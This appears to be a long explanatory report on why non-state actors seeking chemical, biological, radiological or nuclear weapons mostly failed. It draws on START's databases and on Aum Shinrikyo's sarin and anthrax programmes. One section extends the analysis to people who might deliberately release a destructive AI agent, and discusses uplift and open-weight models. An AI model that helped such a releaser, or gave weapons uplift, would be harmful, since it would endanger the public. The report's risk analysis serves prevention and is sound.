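# Why Terrorists Who Wanted Weapons of Mass Destruction Mostly Failed, and What That Predicts About People Who Would Release Destructive AI Agents

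## What does it mean to want a weapon of mass destruction and lack the means?

Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction is the use, or attempted use, of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by groups or individuals acting outside any government. It became a leading concern of security policy after March 1995, when the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, and remained one after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, recalls that the Bush administration was so preoccupied with the prospect of terrorists having such weapons that the United States went to war in Iraq.

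Non-state actors have often sought weapons of mass destruction since 1990 but have killed few people with them. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, summarises the databases on the subject at START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. They record 593 plots, attempts and attacks between 1990 and 2024, and 546 people known to have died from the weapons' effects.

Al-Qaeda shows the same contrast within a single organisation. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, called acquiring weapons, including chemical and nuclear ones, a "religious duty", and in November 2001 he told a Pakistani journalist that he already had both kinds as a deterrent. Four years later, Salama and Hansell reviewed the public evidence in *Does Intent Equal Capability?* and found no reported case of an al-Qaeda affiliate using a weaponised agent of any of the four types in a terrorist attack. They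 did find many reported attempts to acquire one, though most of the reports were uncorroborated. The intent-capability gap is the difference between what an actor wants to do and what it can do.

### Four kinds of weapon

The usual abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials is CBRN. The four types ask very different things of a maker.

Ordinary industry makes and sells many toxic substances, so a plotter can often find something harmful without making anything, and 76.9 percent of Binder's events involve a chemical. A warfare agent is much harder to get. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports that in the twentieth century armies used or stockpiled only about 70 of the huge number of chemicals they investigated, because a usable agent has to be very poisonous, yet its makers must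 be able to handle and store it, and it must survive its release.

Biological weapons use living organisms that cause disease, or toxins, which are poisons that organisms produce. Using a living pathogen requires trained people who can keep it alive and dangerous without infecting themselves, and some pathogens could then spread well beyond the people first exposed. About half of the biological events in Binder's data involve toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

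A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It requires a strong radioactive source but no bomb design, and its likely harm is contamination, fear and expense more than mass death. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States produce it in large industrial plants, so a terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal it, buy it or be given it. Attempts to acquire nuclear materials make up 3 percent of Binder's events.

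Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological warfare, objected to grouping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under one label. He argued that the grouping makes chemical weapons, the most plausible of the three, seem more destructive, and makes a nuclear attack seem more plausible. Biological weapons, which fall between the two, come to seem both easy to get and able to kill multitudes. Analysts who judge cost against that of a nuclear programme then conclude, almost by definition, that the other types are cheap. Binder's figures support at least part of the complaint, since the weapon terrorists most often turn to is far less destructive than the nuclear bomb, which is what makes the label frightening.

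### Mass destruction and crude devices

Officials do not agree on what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (Carus, 2012) found more than 40 official or semi-official definitions, most of them variations on five. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes a US military dictionary that requires a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". The FBI's usage is far wider. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, it includes any chemical or biological substance or high explosive used to harm people, so an ordinary bomb would qualify. In December 2025 a presidential order extended the term to illicit fentanyl, according to the Federal Register's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025).

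A narrower definition works better for the history of terrorism. Here, a weapon of mass destruction is a CBRN weapon that can kill on a large scale, and a crude device is a weapon that uses CBRN material but cannot. The bombs that al-Qaeda in Iraq packed with chlorine in 2006 and 2007 were crude devices. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that the blasts killed people but the chlorine killed no one.

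Much of the argument over whether terrorists have ever "succeeded" depends on where this line is drawn. Nobody in the argument disputes that Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. Zanders reports that commentators afterwards declared it the first time a terrorist organisation had discharged a weapon of mass destruction. Bergen takes the same attack as evidence that a rich organisation with real scientists could not build a true one, and calls what it had a weapon of mass disruption. Zanders himself distinguished terrorism with any toxic substance or germ from terrorism with a warfare agent that an army had developed for its own missions. By that test, Aum Shinrikyo crossed a threshold, whatever the death toll.

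It is hard to tell whether a weapon was "able to kill on a large scale", because the evidence mostly concerns what weapons did rather than what they could have done. A low death toll may come from a weak agent, a bad method or luck that spared the victims. It seems more sensible to judge the agent together with the people and the means of delivering it than to credit a group with a weapon that its members could not use properly.

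A large number of victims does not settle the matter either. In 1984 the Rajneesh religious cult contaminated restaurants in a small Oregon town with a common cause of food poisoning, to keep voters at home during a county election. Zanders reports that 751 people fell ill. The cult caused the sort of harm it had planned, using something nobody would call a weapon of mass destruction. It gave up its attempt to take over the county once its leaders saw that the plot would not change the vote.

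### From the wish to the harm

The path from wanting such a weapon to hurting people with it has six stages. An actor talks about it; plans, by giving people tasks and money; tries to acquire the material or the means to make it; possesses something; attempts to use it; and produces an effect, which may range from one sick person to thousands of dead.

Suppose a small apocalyptic sect decides to destroy a city. Its leader might preach about it for two years without any follower taking a practical step. He might give the sect's savings to two disciples, who give up after some months when they discover that nobody in the group has ever worked in a laboratory. If they persist and find a seller, the seller may be a police officer, or a swindler who sells them something harmless that the sect then guards for a year. Even if the material is real, it may injure one of the disciples before anyone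 can use it. The attack may also misfire, or work only well enough to put six people in hospital and frighten everyone else.

Marek wants the same thing in every version, so the stage at which his plot stops is poor evidence of how much he wanted it, although two years of savings are better evidence of his seriousness than two years of sermons. The stopping point is also ambiguous evidence of what he could have done. An officer who arrests the disciples at the point of sale will never learn whether they would have failed by themselves a month later. For this reason, Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may teach researchers more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do.

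Analysts have often skipped the middle of this sequence. Zanders complained that once a group had shown an interest in chemical or biological weapons, writers on the subject took it virtually for granted that the group would acquire and use them. He traced the habit to an imbalance in what governments know. A government knows its own weak points, such as unprotected ventilation in public buildings, but knows very little about groups that may not exist yet, so the weak points come to define the threat, and what is conceivable is treated as likely. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962 that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Going through the stages one at a time helps guard against both mistakes, because an analyst has to either name the obstacle that would stop a plot or explain how the plotters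 would get through every stage.

### Intent, capability and the obstacles

Intent is a demonstrated wish to obtain or use a weapon of mass destruction, ranging from talk to a funded programme. Capability is the skill, materials, money, organisation and freedom from detection needed to act on that wish. Having more of one does not necessarily make up for lacking another. A sect with ample money and no skill may be no nearer to a weapon than a sect with neither.

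Skill is the hardest part to see from outside, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from colleagues and which written instructions do not convey. An experienced cook, for example, notices that a sauce is about to spoil but usually cannot say how. A lack of tacit knowledge is one possible explanation for Aum Shinrikyo's poor results, despite the scientists among its members and the hundreds of millions of dollars it had from its followers.

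To study these obstacles, Zanders adapted his "assimilation model", which he had built for states. In this model, the promoters of a new weapon must get over a series of thresholds and accept the opportunity cost, meaning whatever else they could have done with the same people and money. Some thresholds that matter to a state barely apply to a terrorist group, while others are much higher. Zanders concluded that terrorists could feasibly acquire chemical or biological weapons, but that they faced "enormous obstacles" and that what they made would very probably fall well below military quality.

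Interdiction is when police, intelligence services or armed forces stop a plot. Substitution is when a plotter switches from a difficult weapon to an easier one. Binder found 32 plots that the plotters themselves are known to have abandoned, and in 12 of them a plot with conventional weapons followed. The number is small, and Binder adds that unknown others may have considered a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon before carrying out a successful conventional attack. Plotters can also switch back to the more difficult weapon. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by an Islamic State controller in Syria dropped a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and returned to a chemical plan, which the authorities then stopped.

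Substitution makes "failure" ambiguous, because a terrorist who gives up on poison and turns to explosives has failed only at making a CBRN weapon. Binder suggests that a government might do better to leave a hopeless chemical plot alone for a while than to push the plotters towards a bomb that would work.

Insider access and uplift can help someone get around these obstacles. An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access to dangerous materials, tools or knowledge. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using a tool, such as an AI model.

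### Terrorists, insurgents and criminals

START's *T2V Data Codebook*, following the consortium's Global Terrorism Database, defines terrorism as the actual or threatened use of illegal force or violence by a non-state actor to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. The actor may be a large organisation, a cell of a few friends or one person. The definition excludes state programmes and secret services, even when they poison people.

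Insurgents fight a government for control of territory, and they use chemicals mainly as battlefield weapons. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in Binder's data took place during an active insurgency. Insurgent groups often have more resources than terrorist groups and a more stable place to work, and Binder thinks analysts have done harm by treating the two as one for decades. Some organisations are both. The Islamic State held cities and fielded what Bergen calls a terrorist army of some 30,000 fighters, while also directing plots abroad like the one in Sydney.

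Ordinary criminals act from personal motives such as revenge, profit or a grudge against an employer. The boundary with terrorism is blurred because the database's definition of terrorism allows for economic goals, so START keeps a separate, still experimental file of criminal events. Criminals complicate the link between skill and harm. Binder identifies 12 individuals whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in all. All 12 had a criminal motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Access to materials explains some of the criminal cases. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii whose enterprise included a fumigation company used an industrial chemical against nightclubs five times.

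### The person who releases an AI agent

AI could help a person cause mass destruction, or it could do the harm itself. The first case is called uplift: the AI model advises, but a person still has to make and use the weapon. Bergen raises this possibility when asking whether AI and synthetic biology will lower the barriers that kept terrorists from true weapons of mass destruction. The second case involves an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A releaser is a person who deliberately sets an AI agent running to do harm without further control. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its developer can no longer withdraw it or watch how people use it.

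Someone who releases a destructive AI agent would pass through the same stages as Marek's sect, from talk to effect. At the last stage, an agent that causes a costly nuisance would differ from one that kills on a large scale as much as a chlorine bomb differs from a nuclear one. The stages in between may look quite different from Marek's, since someone who downloads a model has no seller to meet and no poison to keep in a garage. Which of the obstacles that stopped terrorists came from the physical nature of the weapons, and which came from the plotters' secrecy, their organisation and the easier ways of killing available to them?

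## How often have terrorists tried, and what came of it?

Most of the figures in circulation on how many terrorists tried to use weapons of mass destruction, and how far they got, come from START, a University of Maryland consortium. Its researchers keep three linked databases. One lists events, one lists the individuals behind them, and a small new one covers purely criminal cases.

### What START counts as an event

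START's team built its own database because it distrusted the existing ones. On the *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, which hosts the data, the team writes that earlier datasets either covered a very narrow subject or recorded too little about each incident, and that most of their compilers treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check whether an incident had really happened. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the new database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The present event database continues it online.

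An incident must meet three criteria to enter the database. It must be intentional, which rules out industrial accidents. It must involve actual, planned or threatened violence against people or property. The people responsible must also have acted independently of any state, though a group that received materials or training from a government can still qualify if the government did not direct the operation. START excludes purely criminal events but keeps some suspected criminal cases where the target or circumstances suggest an ideological motive.

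An "event" in the data can be anything from a conversation about seeking an agent to the Tokyo subway attack. In *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, a preview of the data by Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), the lowest category ranges from a group discussing whether to seek an agent to a failed attempt to acquire one. Above it come possession without use, and then attack. START also classifies each event by the agent the plotters intended to use, regardless of what they obtained, which can make a plot look more ambitious in the data than it was in practice.

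The researchers work only from public material such as news reports and court records. According to Binder, they used no restricted government files and did not interview investigators. They gathered new events up to June 2024, so the figures below stop there, and also searched back to January 2000 for older cases that had come to light late. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as 31 December 2024, and *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* (Binder, April 2025) repeats the total of 593 events.

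### How START checks its sources

*Speaking Truth to Sources* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2016) describes how the team dealt with doubtful reports. Officials would use the data to make policy, and many of the reported incidents were controversial, so the team wanted at least to measure its confidence in each one. Ackerman and Pinson call a source credible to the extent that another competent and disinterested source would report the same thing about the same event, and a record valid to the extent that it matches what happened. Researchers who rely on secondhand reports almost never have a perfect account to compare a record with, so Ackerman and Pinson proposed estimating the validity of an event's record from the credibility of all its sources. They also flag details on which the sources disagree, such as the number of victims.

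Three newspapers might report that police have seized poison from a rebel cell, all relying on one statement from an interior ministry that is fighting those rebels. The three reports then count as a single source, and that source has a stake in the story. If each event has a confidence rating, an analyst can leave out the weak ones and see whether the results change. Binder's summary does not break down its totals by confidence, so a reader cannot tell from it how many of the 593 events rest on poor evidence.

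### From 593 events to 546 deaths

Of the 593 events, 284 reached an attack or an attempted attack. The other 309 ended earlier because the plotters gave up or failed, or because the authorities stopped them. Chemical agents featured in 83.5 percent of the 284 attacks and attempts, and biological agents in 28, or 9.9 percent. Every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has involved a toxin rather than a living organism. Radiological attacks and attempts make up 1.7 percent of all events, and the last took place in 2009. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), which draws on POICN, also found that chemical terrorism is the most common form and has caused the most casualties.

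The agent killed nobody in most of the 284 attacks. START could confirm that it killed someone in 65 of them and injured someone in 159. The 65 are about 23 percent of the attacks, so the "31.3%" printed beside that number in Binder's report must be a mistake. For 28 attacks, there is too little public information to tell how many people the agent killed. Excluding them raises the share with a confirmed death to about 25 percent.

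The attacks are known to have killed 546 people and injured at least 5,845. That is about 16 deaths a year worldwide, and about eight for each attack that killed anyone. Binder thinks the real numbers are probably higher because of gaps in the data. The usual figure for Aum Shinrikyo's Tokyo attack is more than 5,500 injuries, which would leave fewer than 350 for all the other attacks in 35 years. Either most of those attacks hurt very few people or START uses a lower figure for Tokyo.

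The death toll depends on which deaths one counts. In late 2022, when the database covered events only through 2020, it showed 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries from 565 events. The later edition has more events but only 546 deaths, probably because it counts only people killed by the chemical or biological agent itself, while the 980 include people who died in the same incidents from other causes. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs would produce this difference, since the explosions, not the chlorine, killed people. This account uses the lower figure because it is the better guide to what CBRN weapons have done.

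### Which causes, and what "success" means

Islamist groups and individuals account for a third of all events. Ethnonationalists, who fight for a people or a territory, account for about a fifth. The table gives Binder's counts, with three of his smallest categories combined.

| Motive | Events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Share of events that reached an attack or attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
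| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Suspected criminal | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Sikh, environmental and other | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| All | 593 | 284 | 48% |

The last column, which Binder's report misleadingly labels "success %", shows only how often a recorded plot got as far as an attempt. An attempt counts as a success even if the device fails to work or the attack harms nobody.

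Even read that way, the percentages are weak evidence of skill. All 22 recorded events involving anti-abortion activists were attacks, but that doesn't show that the activists were more capable than Aum Shinrikyo. They may have chosen methods that were easy to carry out, or people outside their circle may never have heard of the plots they dropped. The share for unknown motives is probably high for a similar reason, because an attack leaves evidence even when the perpetrators are never caught, while an abandoned plot usually leaves none.

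Formal organisations were responsible for 64.4 percent of events, individuals for 14.2 percent, and small autonomous cells for 7.8 percent. These cells typically have two to nine members who share an ideology but take no orders from a larger group. The type of actor is unknown for the remaining events.

### Three surges and a long decline

The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally fallen since about 2000, with notable exceptions in 2005 and from 2014 to 2017. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017.

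Three groups caused most of the peaks in attacks: Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in the early 1990s, Al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, between 2014 and 2017. A smaller rise in 2010 came mostly from Afghanistan, which had nine of that year's 12 attacks. Since 2021, every attack in the database has occurred in Ukraine or Russia. Binder treats 1998 separately because the Chinese government reported 22 events that year and attributed all of them to one group. The database has only two events from China in the other 34 years.

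Plots that never reached an attack followed a different course. They increased fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, dropped sharply, and then revived twice, from 2008 to 2012 and from 2015 to 2020. The later revival included 36 known plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped. Binder connects it with the Islamic State's operations abroad, because it followed the rise and collapse of the group's attacks by a year or two. He adds that the surges and declines in such plots seem to match periods of stronger enforcement. A year with many foiled plots may therefore have had more plotters or more police looking for them.

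In the United States, recorded attempts have increased much more than attacks. Ackerman and colleagues counted 88 events up to 2013, of which 47 were attacks, six involved possession and 35 were plots or failed acquisitions. A decade later, Binder counted 125 events, an increase of 37, but only 49 attacks, an increase of two. The comparison is rough because START has also added older cases and may have reclassified others.

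Some of the recent decline may come from delay, since plots can take years to become public. The database gained 76 events between the POICN release that ran through 2017 and the January 2025 version. No year after 2017 had more than ten events, so 2018 to 2024 can account for at most 70 of these, and at least six must date from 2017 or earlier. That is too few to suggest that the decline is an illusion, though the counts for the most recent years are the most likely to rise.

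Binder and his colleague Gary Ackerman take the threat seriously despite the decline. In *CBRN Terrorism* (2023), they expect most events to remain simple and low-end, and they warn governments against exaggerating the danger. But they also think the chance of a true mass-destruction attack will persist, and might grow, because new technologies make the weapons easier to acquire and the Islamic State has set a precedent.

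### Who the plotters were

The actor database covers 541 identified people who used or tried to obtain such weapons between 1932 and 2024, a much longer period than the event database covers. It includes criminals as well as ideological plotters. Formal groups accounted for 260 of these people and small cells for 97, while 184 acted alone. Most of the lone actors (136) had a criminal motive. Only 11 of the 168 Islamists acted alone.

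START's researchers could not find out how much education and experience most of these 541 people had. The level of education is unknown for 393 of them. Among the other 148, five had not finished high school, 38 had a high-school education, 51 had some undergraduate education and 54 had some postgraduate education. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field, and degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering were also prominent.

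About 70 percent of the people whose education is known had at least some higher education. This seems to conflict with one of Binder's main conclusions, that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience. He writes that even among those who managed to mount attacks, the vast majority had low technical ability.

The two findings can both be true. Someone with two years of a business degree counts as educated but may know nothing useful about poisons. Journalists are also more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than another's lack of college, so the 148 are probably better educated than the 393. But Binder's conclusion about skill rests on his reading of public reports, which he acknowledges often omit prior experience too. He gives no count of how many plotters had relevant experience. Most plotters were probably amateurs, but the evidence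 is weaker than a database of 541 people might suggest.

The 12 criminals who each killed five or more people show that harm has not depended on advanced education. START's criminal event database, still a prototype, has 71 events, nearly all from 2014 to 2023, in which the perpetrators caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. The 48 criminal attacks and attempts injured more than half as many people as the 284 ideological ones START found over 35 years. START also added some notable cases from 2005 to 2013, which raises the average. Even so, Binder's explanation for the large numbers is plausible. Criminals often used a chemical or a toxin against the public to punish an employer or a business rival, and were often ignorant of the risk to bystanders or indifferent to it. Insiders also took part more often than one might expect, which gave some of them easy access to materials.

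### What the counts miss

START cannot count plots that nobody discovered, such as when a few friends talk about poison for a month and then lose interest. Ackerman and Pinson cite research on START's wider terrorism database that found the media are less likely to report thwarted plots, and events in places with little news coverage. The true number of attempts is therefore larger than 593, and the share that led to an attack is probably smaller than 48 percent.

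Large attacks are much harder to miss. Ackerman and Pinson also describe an argument from an older study of newspapers that violent events above a certain size get reported without selection bias. If that holds here, the most reliable number in the database is the number of attacks that killed many people, and the least reliable is the number of attempts. A covert poisoning mistaken for an ordinary outbreak of illness would be an exception.

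Countries also differ in how much they disclose. The United States accounts for 21 percent of events in the database and 35 percent of the identified individuals. Binder doubts that Americans are so much more inclined to seek these weapons, and thinks the main reason for these high shares is that American courts publish more than courts elsewhere. In the criminal database, the American share is 62 percent.

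Attacks and attempted attacks made up 49 of 125 events in the United States and 42 of 52 in Iraq. Iraqi insurgents may have been better at carrying out their plans, but it seems just as likely that failed plots in wartime Iraq left no court files. The records also seem incomplete for ethnonationalist groups. These groups were behind 126 events, but START has identified only 18 people with that motive.

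Public sources can include invented events as well as omit real ones. Ackerman and Pinson observe that some governments conceal terrorism because it embarrasses them, while others exaggerate it to justify pursuing their enemies. The 22 Chinese events of 1998 make up almost 4 percent of the world total for 35 years. They may all have happened as reported, but the reports came from a government. Terrorists make false claims too. In 2001 Osama bin Laden said he had chemical and nuclear weapons, and any dataset whose compilers accepted such claims would wrongly list al-Qaeda as having nuclear weapons. Sometimes investigators have good evidence and still cannot tell whether an event, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, was an attack or an accident.

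Other researchers have used different criteria. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) covers poisonings from 1946 to 2015 that were indiscriminate or had more than four victims. It selects cases by the scale and type of attack, whereas START selects them by motive. The *CBRN Cases Database*, which the London treaty-verification organisation VERTIC built to help governments enforce the law, tracks legal proceedings and their outcomes. Neither source provides an alternative estimate of how often terrorists have tried.

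START's totals also depend on which events are counted. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) counts 224 of POICN's 517 events as uses of a weapon, while Binder's total of 284 also includes attempted attacks and covers seven more years.

The 122 attacks that took place during an active insurgency, 43 percent of the total, may distort the count most for anyone interested in terrorism. Without them, 162 remain, or fewer than five a year. Japan and China account for 50 of those, most of them the work of Aum Shinrikyo and of the single group that the Chinese government blamed in 1998. That leaves about 112 attacks and attempts in the rest of the world over 35 years, 49 of them in the United States.

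## Why were money, scientists and territory not enough for Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State?

Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State caused two of the main peaks in START's count of attacks, and they were also the best-equipped groups in the record. Aum Shinrikyo had a fortune, a staff of science graduates and five years with little police interference. The Islamic State had tens of thousands of fighters, income from taxes and a city with a university. Both did somewhat better than other groups, since each made a real warfare agent, but the deaths that investigators have tied to those agents number in the tens. They should have done much better than the rest if terrorists mostly fail because they are poor, unskilled and hunted.

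### From yoga school to weapons factory

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He soon began to predict the end of the world, took the name Shoko Asahara and claimed that only he could save his followers. The fullest account of what followed is *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo") (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the work.

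Aum Shinrikyo grew from 1,300 members in 1987 to about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Of these, 390 had taken vows, which meant cutting off their families and handing over everything they owned. Others paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood in a ceremony. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara recruited at universities, and the six leaders closest to the weapons work included a physicist from a steel company's research department, a telecommunications engineer, a young doctor, a virologist and an organic chemist.

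The cult became violent gradually. In 1988 its leaders hid the accidental death of a member, early in 1989 they killed another who knew about it, and that November they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara and 24 followers then stood for parliament in February 1990. The campaign cost about $7 million, and he won 1,783 votes out of half a million. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving and told his disciples to obtain a biological weapon.

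Danzig's team held 25 interviews with former members between 2008 and 2012, several with men on death row. The prison limited each interview to an hour and allowed no recordings. Twenty of the interviews were with just two people, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and Asahara's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa. Seiichi Endo, the virologist who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, so the account of his failures comes from colleagues, including Tsuchiya, who was his rival. The table follows the team's chronology.

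| Period | Biological programme | Chemical programme | Police and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Releases of supposed botulinum toxin harm nobody | Work starts at a new rural site | Police arrest three leaders over a land purchase; the cult dismantles both programmes |
| 1992–93 | Endo restarts with anthrax; releases in mid-1993 harm nobody | Tsuchiya first makes sarin; two attempts to kill a rival religious leader fail | Neighbours complain of a stench; the cult moves the work to the countryside |
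| 1994 | An attempt to poison a hostile lawyer fails | Sarin kills eight people in the city of Matsumoto; VX, another nerve agent, kills one man; accidents at the factory | Police suspect a Matsumoto victim, then find traces of sarin production near the factory |
| January to March 1995 | A release in a Tokyo station harms nobody | The cult destroys its stock, then makes a hurried batch and attacks the subway | A newspaper reports the traces; police plan a raid for 22 March |

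As far as investigators can tell, Endo's programme never made anyone ill. One follower fell into a tank of what the cult believed was a deadly poison and nearly drowned, but stayed healthy. Scientists analysed a surviving sample of the anthrax released in 1993 and found that it was a harmless strain of the kind vets use to vaccinate animals. Bleek mentions reports that some birds and pets died nearby, but nobody established the cause.

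The cult's chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto to kill judges who seemed likely to rule against it in a civil case. The judges survived, but the wind carried the gas to neighbouring homes, where it killed eight people and injured 200. The subway attack killed 13 people nine months later. The cult also killed a man with VX in December 1994 because it took him for a police informer. Danzig's team lists this killing in its chronology, yet describes the cult's small attacks with agents other than sarin as consistent failures.

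Asahara wanted far more than this. From the summer of 1993 the cult built a factory to make sarin on a military scale, with about 100 members working round the clock. The United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. In the first edition of *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) thought the factory had produced a little sarin. After further interviews they concluded that it had produced none, and that all the sarin the cult ever used had come from small laboratories.

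The number of people injured in the subway attack is also uncertain. Prosecutors first counted 3,796. The total later rose to 6,252, but that figure consists mainly of people who sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical injury, though doctors found lasting effects on memory and movement in some victims years later.

The cult made little progress toward nuclear weapons. In 1993 it acquired a remote sheep station in Western Australia, hoping to mine uranium, and Asahara flew out with 24 followers. Customs officers seized part of the luggage, a court fined Endo and Nakagawa, and Australia refused visas for a second visit. The cult sold the land a year later. It had no real plan for turning ore into a bomb. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, by Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), treats both the nuclear and chemical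 projects as problems of complex engineering. The chemical factory is the better test of that view, because there the cult had the materials.

### Skill that could not come from books

Danzig's team attributes much of the difference between the two programmes to tacit knowledge. They argue that a chemist with ordinary training can get a long way by reading, while a similarly trained biologist who takes up an unfamiliar organism has to learn by doing, as with a sport or a foreign language. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", Danzig said at the launch of the first edition, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

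Endo lacked that feel. He had left unfinished research on viruses to join the cult, and both of his weapons projects used bacteria. A professor at his old university told Danzig's team that a skilled collaborator had needed six months at the Pasteur Institute to learn one delicate laboratory method, which Endo may have tried to learn from published papers.

This evidence suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge caused the failure, but it does not rule out other causes. The second programme used harmless anthrax, so it had failed before anyone's skill at growing bacteria could matter. The cult had avoided ordinary suppliers because it feared that the authorities would trace the purchase, so secrecy also contributed to the failure. On the other hand, Nakagawa and another leader recalled that the project's members knew the material was harmless and believed that Endo could make it lethal, a belief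 that an experienced bacteriologist would probably have discouraged. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had got past one obstacle, the next would very likely have stopped it. He had worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, so his agreement with its findings is not independent confirmation. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, a separate study, similarly concludes in its abstract that mass-casualty bioterrorism demands far more than the cult's impressive resources and motivation.

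Tsuchiya, a researcher with a master's degree in chemistry, started from a university library and made his first small amount of sarin within about a month of getting a laboratory. His superiors then asked for a factory, but neither he nor the two men in charge, the physicist Hideo Murai and a colleague named Kazuyoshi Takizawa, had ever run a production plant. Nakagawa believed that they had no idea how to manage such a project and had simply tried to enlarge the laboratory process. Hurried building work caused leaks, and the cult tried unsuccessfully to hire Russian engineers to repair the plant. Chemists can learn about a reaction by reading, but industrial production also requires skills that people learn on the job. The cult's chemical programme therefore ran into the problem of tacit knowledge too, though later than the biological one.

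### Loyalty, rank and secrecy

A government or a company that needs a bacteriologist can advertise for one. Danzig's team argues that a secret group has to choose from the people it already trusts, and that this limits a weapons programme more than a lack of money does. Aum Shinrikyo had the money to buy most of what it wanted, but it gave each project to whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified. Its leaders did much of the work themselves, including the attacks. This kept the programme secret but left it dependent on about a dozen people who had many other duties.

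Promotion in the cult depended on faith and fundraising. Endo had suggested the blood ceremony, which brought in money, and he rose to "Minister of Health" in the imitation government that Asahara set up in 1994. His rank protected his programme through years of failure. In November 1993 the cult attacked a rival religious leader with sarin and Endo's toxin at the same time, apparently because Endo wanted to claim part of the credit.

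Tsuchiya, who could make a weapon, was a quiet and junior member. Murai gave him four trusted assistants, among them Murai's wife, Nakagawa's girlfriend and a bodyguard, and Tsuchiya said he could not refuse them because they all ranked above him. When the leaders chose a production method that he thought was wrong, he protested to Murai and got a severe scolding. He told his interviewers that the two men behind the method knew nothing about chemistry. One of those two was Nakagawa, the interviewers' other main informant, so Tsuchiya's criticism may partly reflect an old quarrel. But Tsuchiya and Nakagawa agreed that the cult had put the wrong people in charge.

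Because followers took Asahara's orders as the will of God, he could start a weapons programme overnight, spend whatever he liked on it and meet hardly any resistance. Two of the murders also served partly as a means of control, since leaders who had killed together could not easily leave. No one seems to have hesitated when the cult moved from strangling a man to trying to poison a city. The hierarchy helped the cult begin the work, but it was also a handicap, because the work needed critical people to succeed.

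### Haste, accidents and the lack of honest tests

Asahara's enthusiasms changed quickly. He and his scientists took ideas from science fiction and television cartoons, discussed plasma weapons and giant mirrors in space, and switched projects when one became difficult. While Tsuchiya was working on sarin, his superiors also had him make drugs, explosives and other poisons. When asked why the cult returned to military plans in 1992, Nakagawa could give no reason except Asahara's mood.

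The cult usually began production before anyone had shown that the product worked. It tested material from its first biological programme on mice, but some of the mice died for unclear reasons, which left enough doubt for the work to go on. In the anthrax programme it went straight to making large batches. Nakagawa and another leader, Kiyohide Hayakawa, both suspected that the material was useless, because people had breathed it in by accident and stayed well. Endo blamed the spraying equipment instead. The equipment was also bad, because the cult insisted on building its own, and Nakagawa said that one pump "spouted like a whale". Since both the material and the equipment were faulty in every attack, each person could blame the part that somebody else had made, and no outside expert could settle the matter. Global Security Newswire reports that leaders also exaggerated the progress of their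 own projects to please Asahara.

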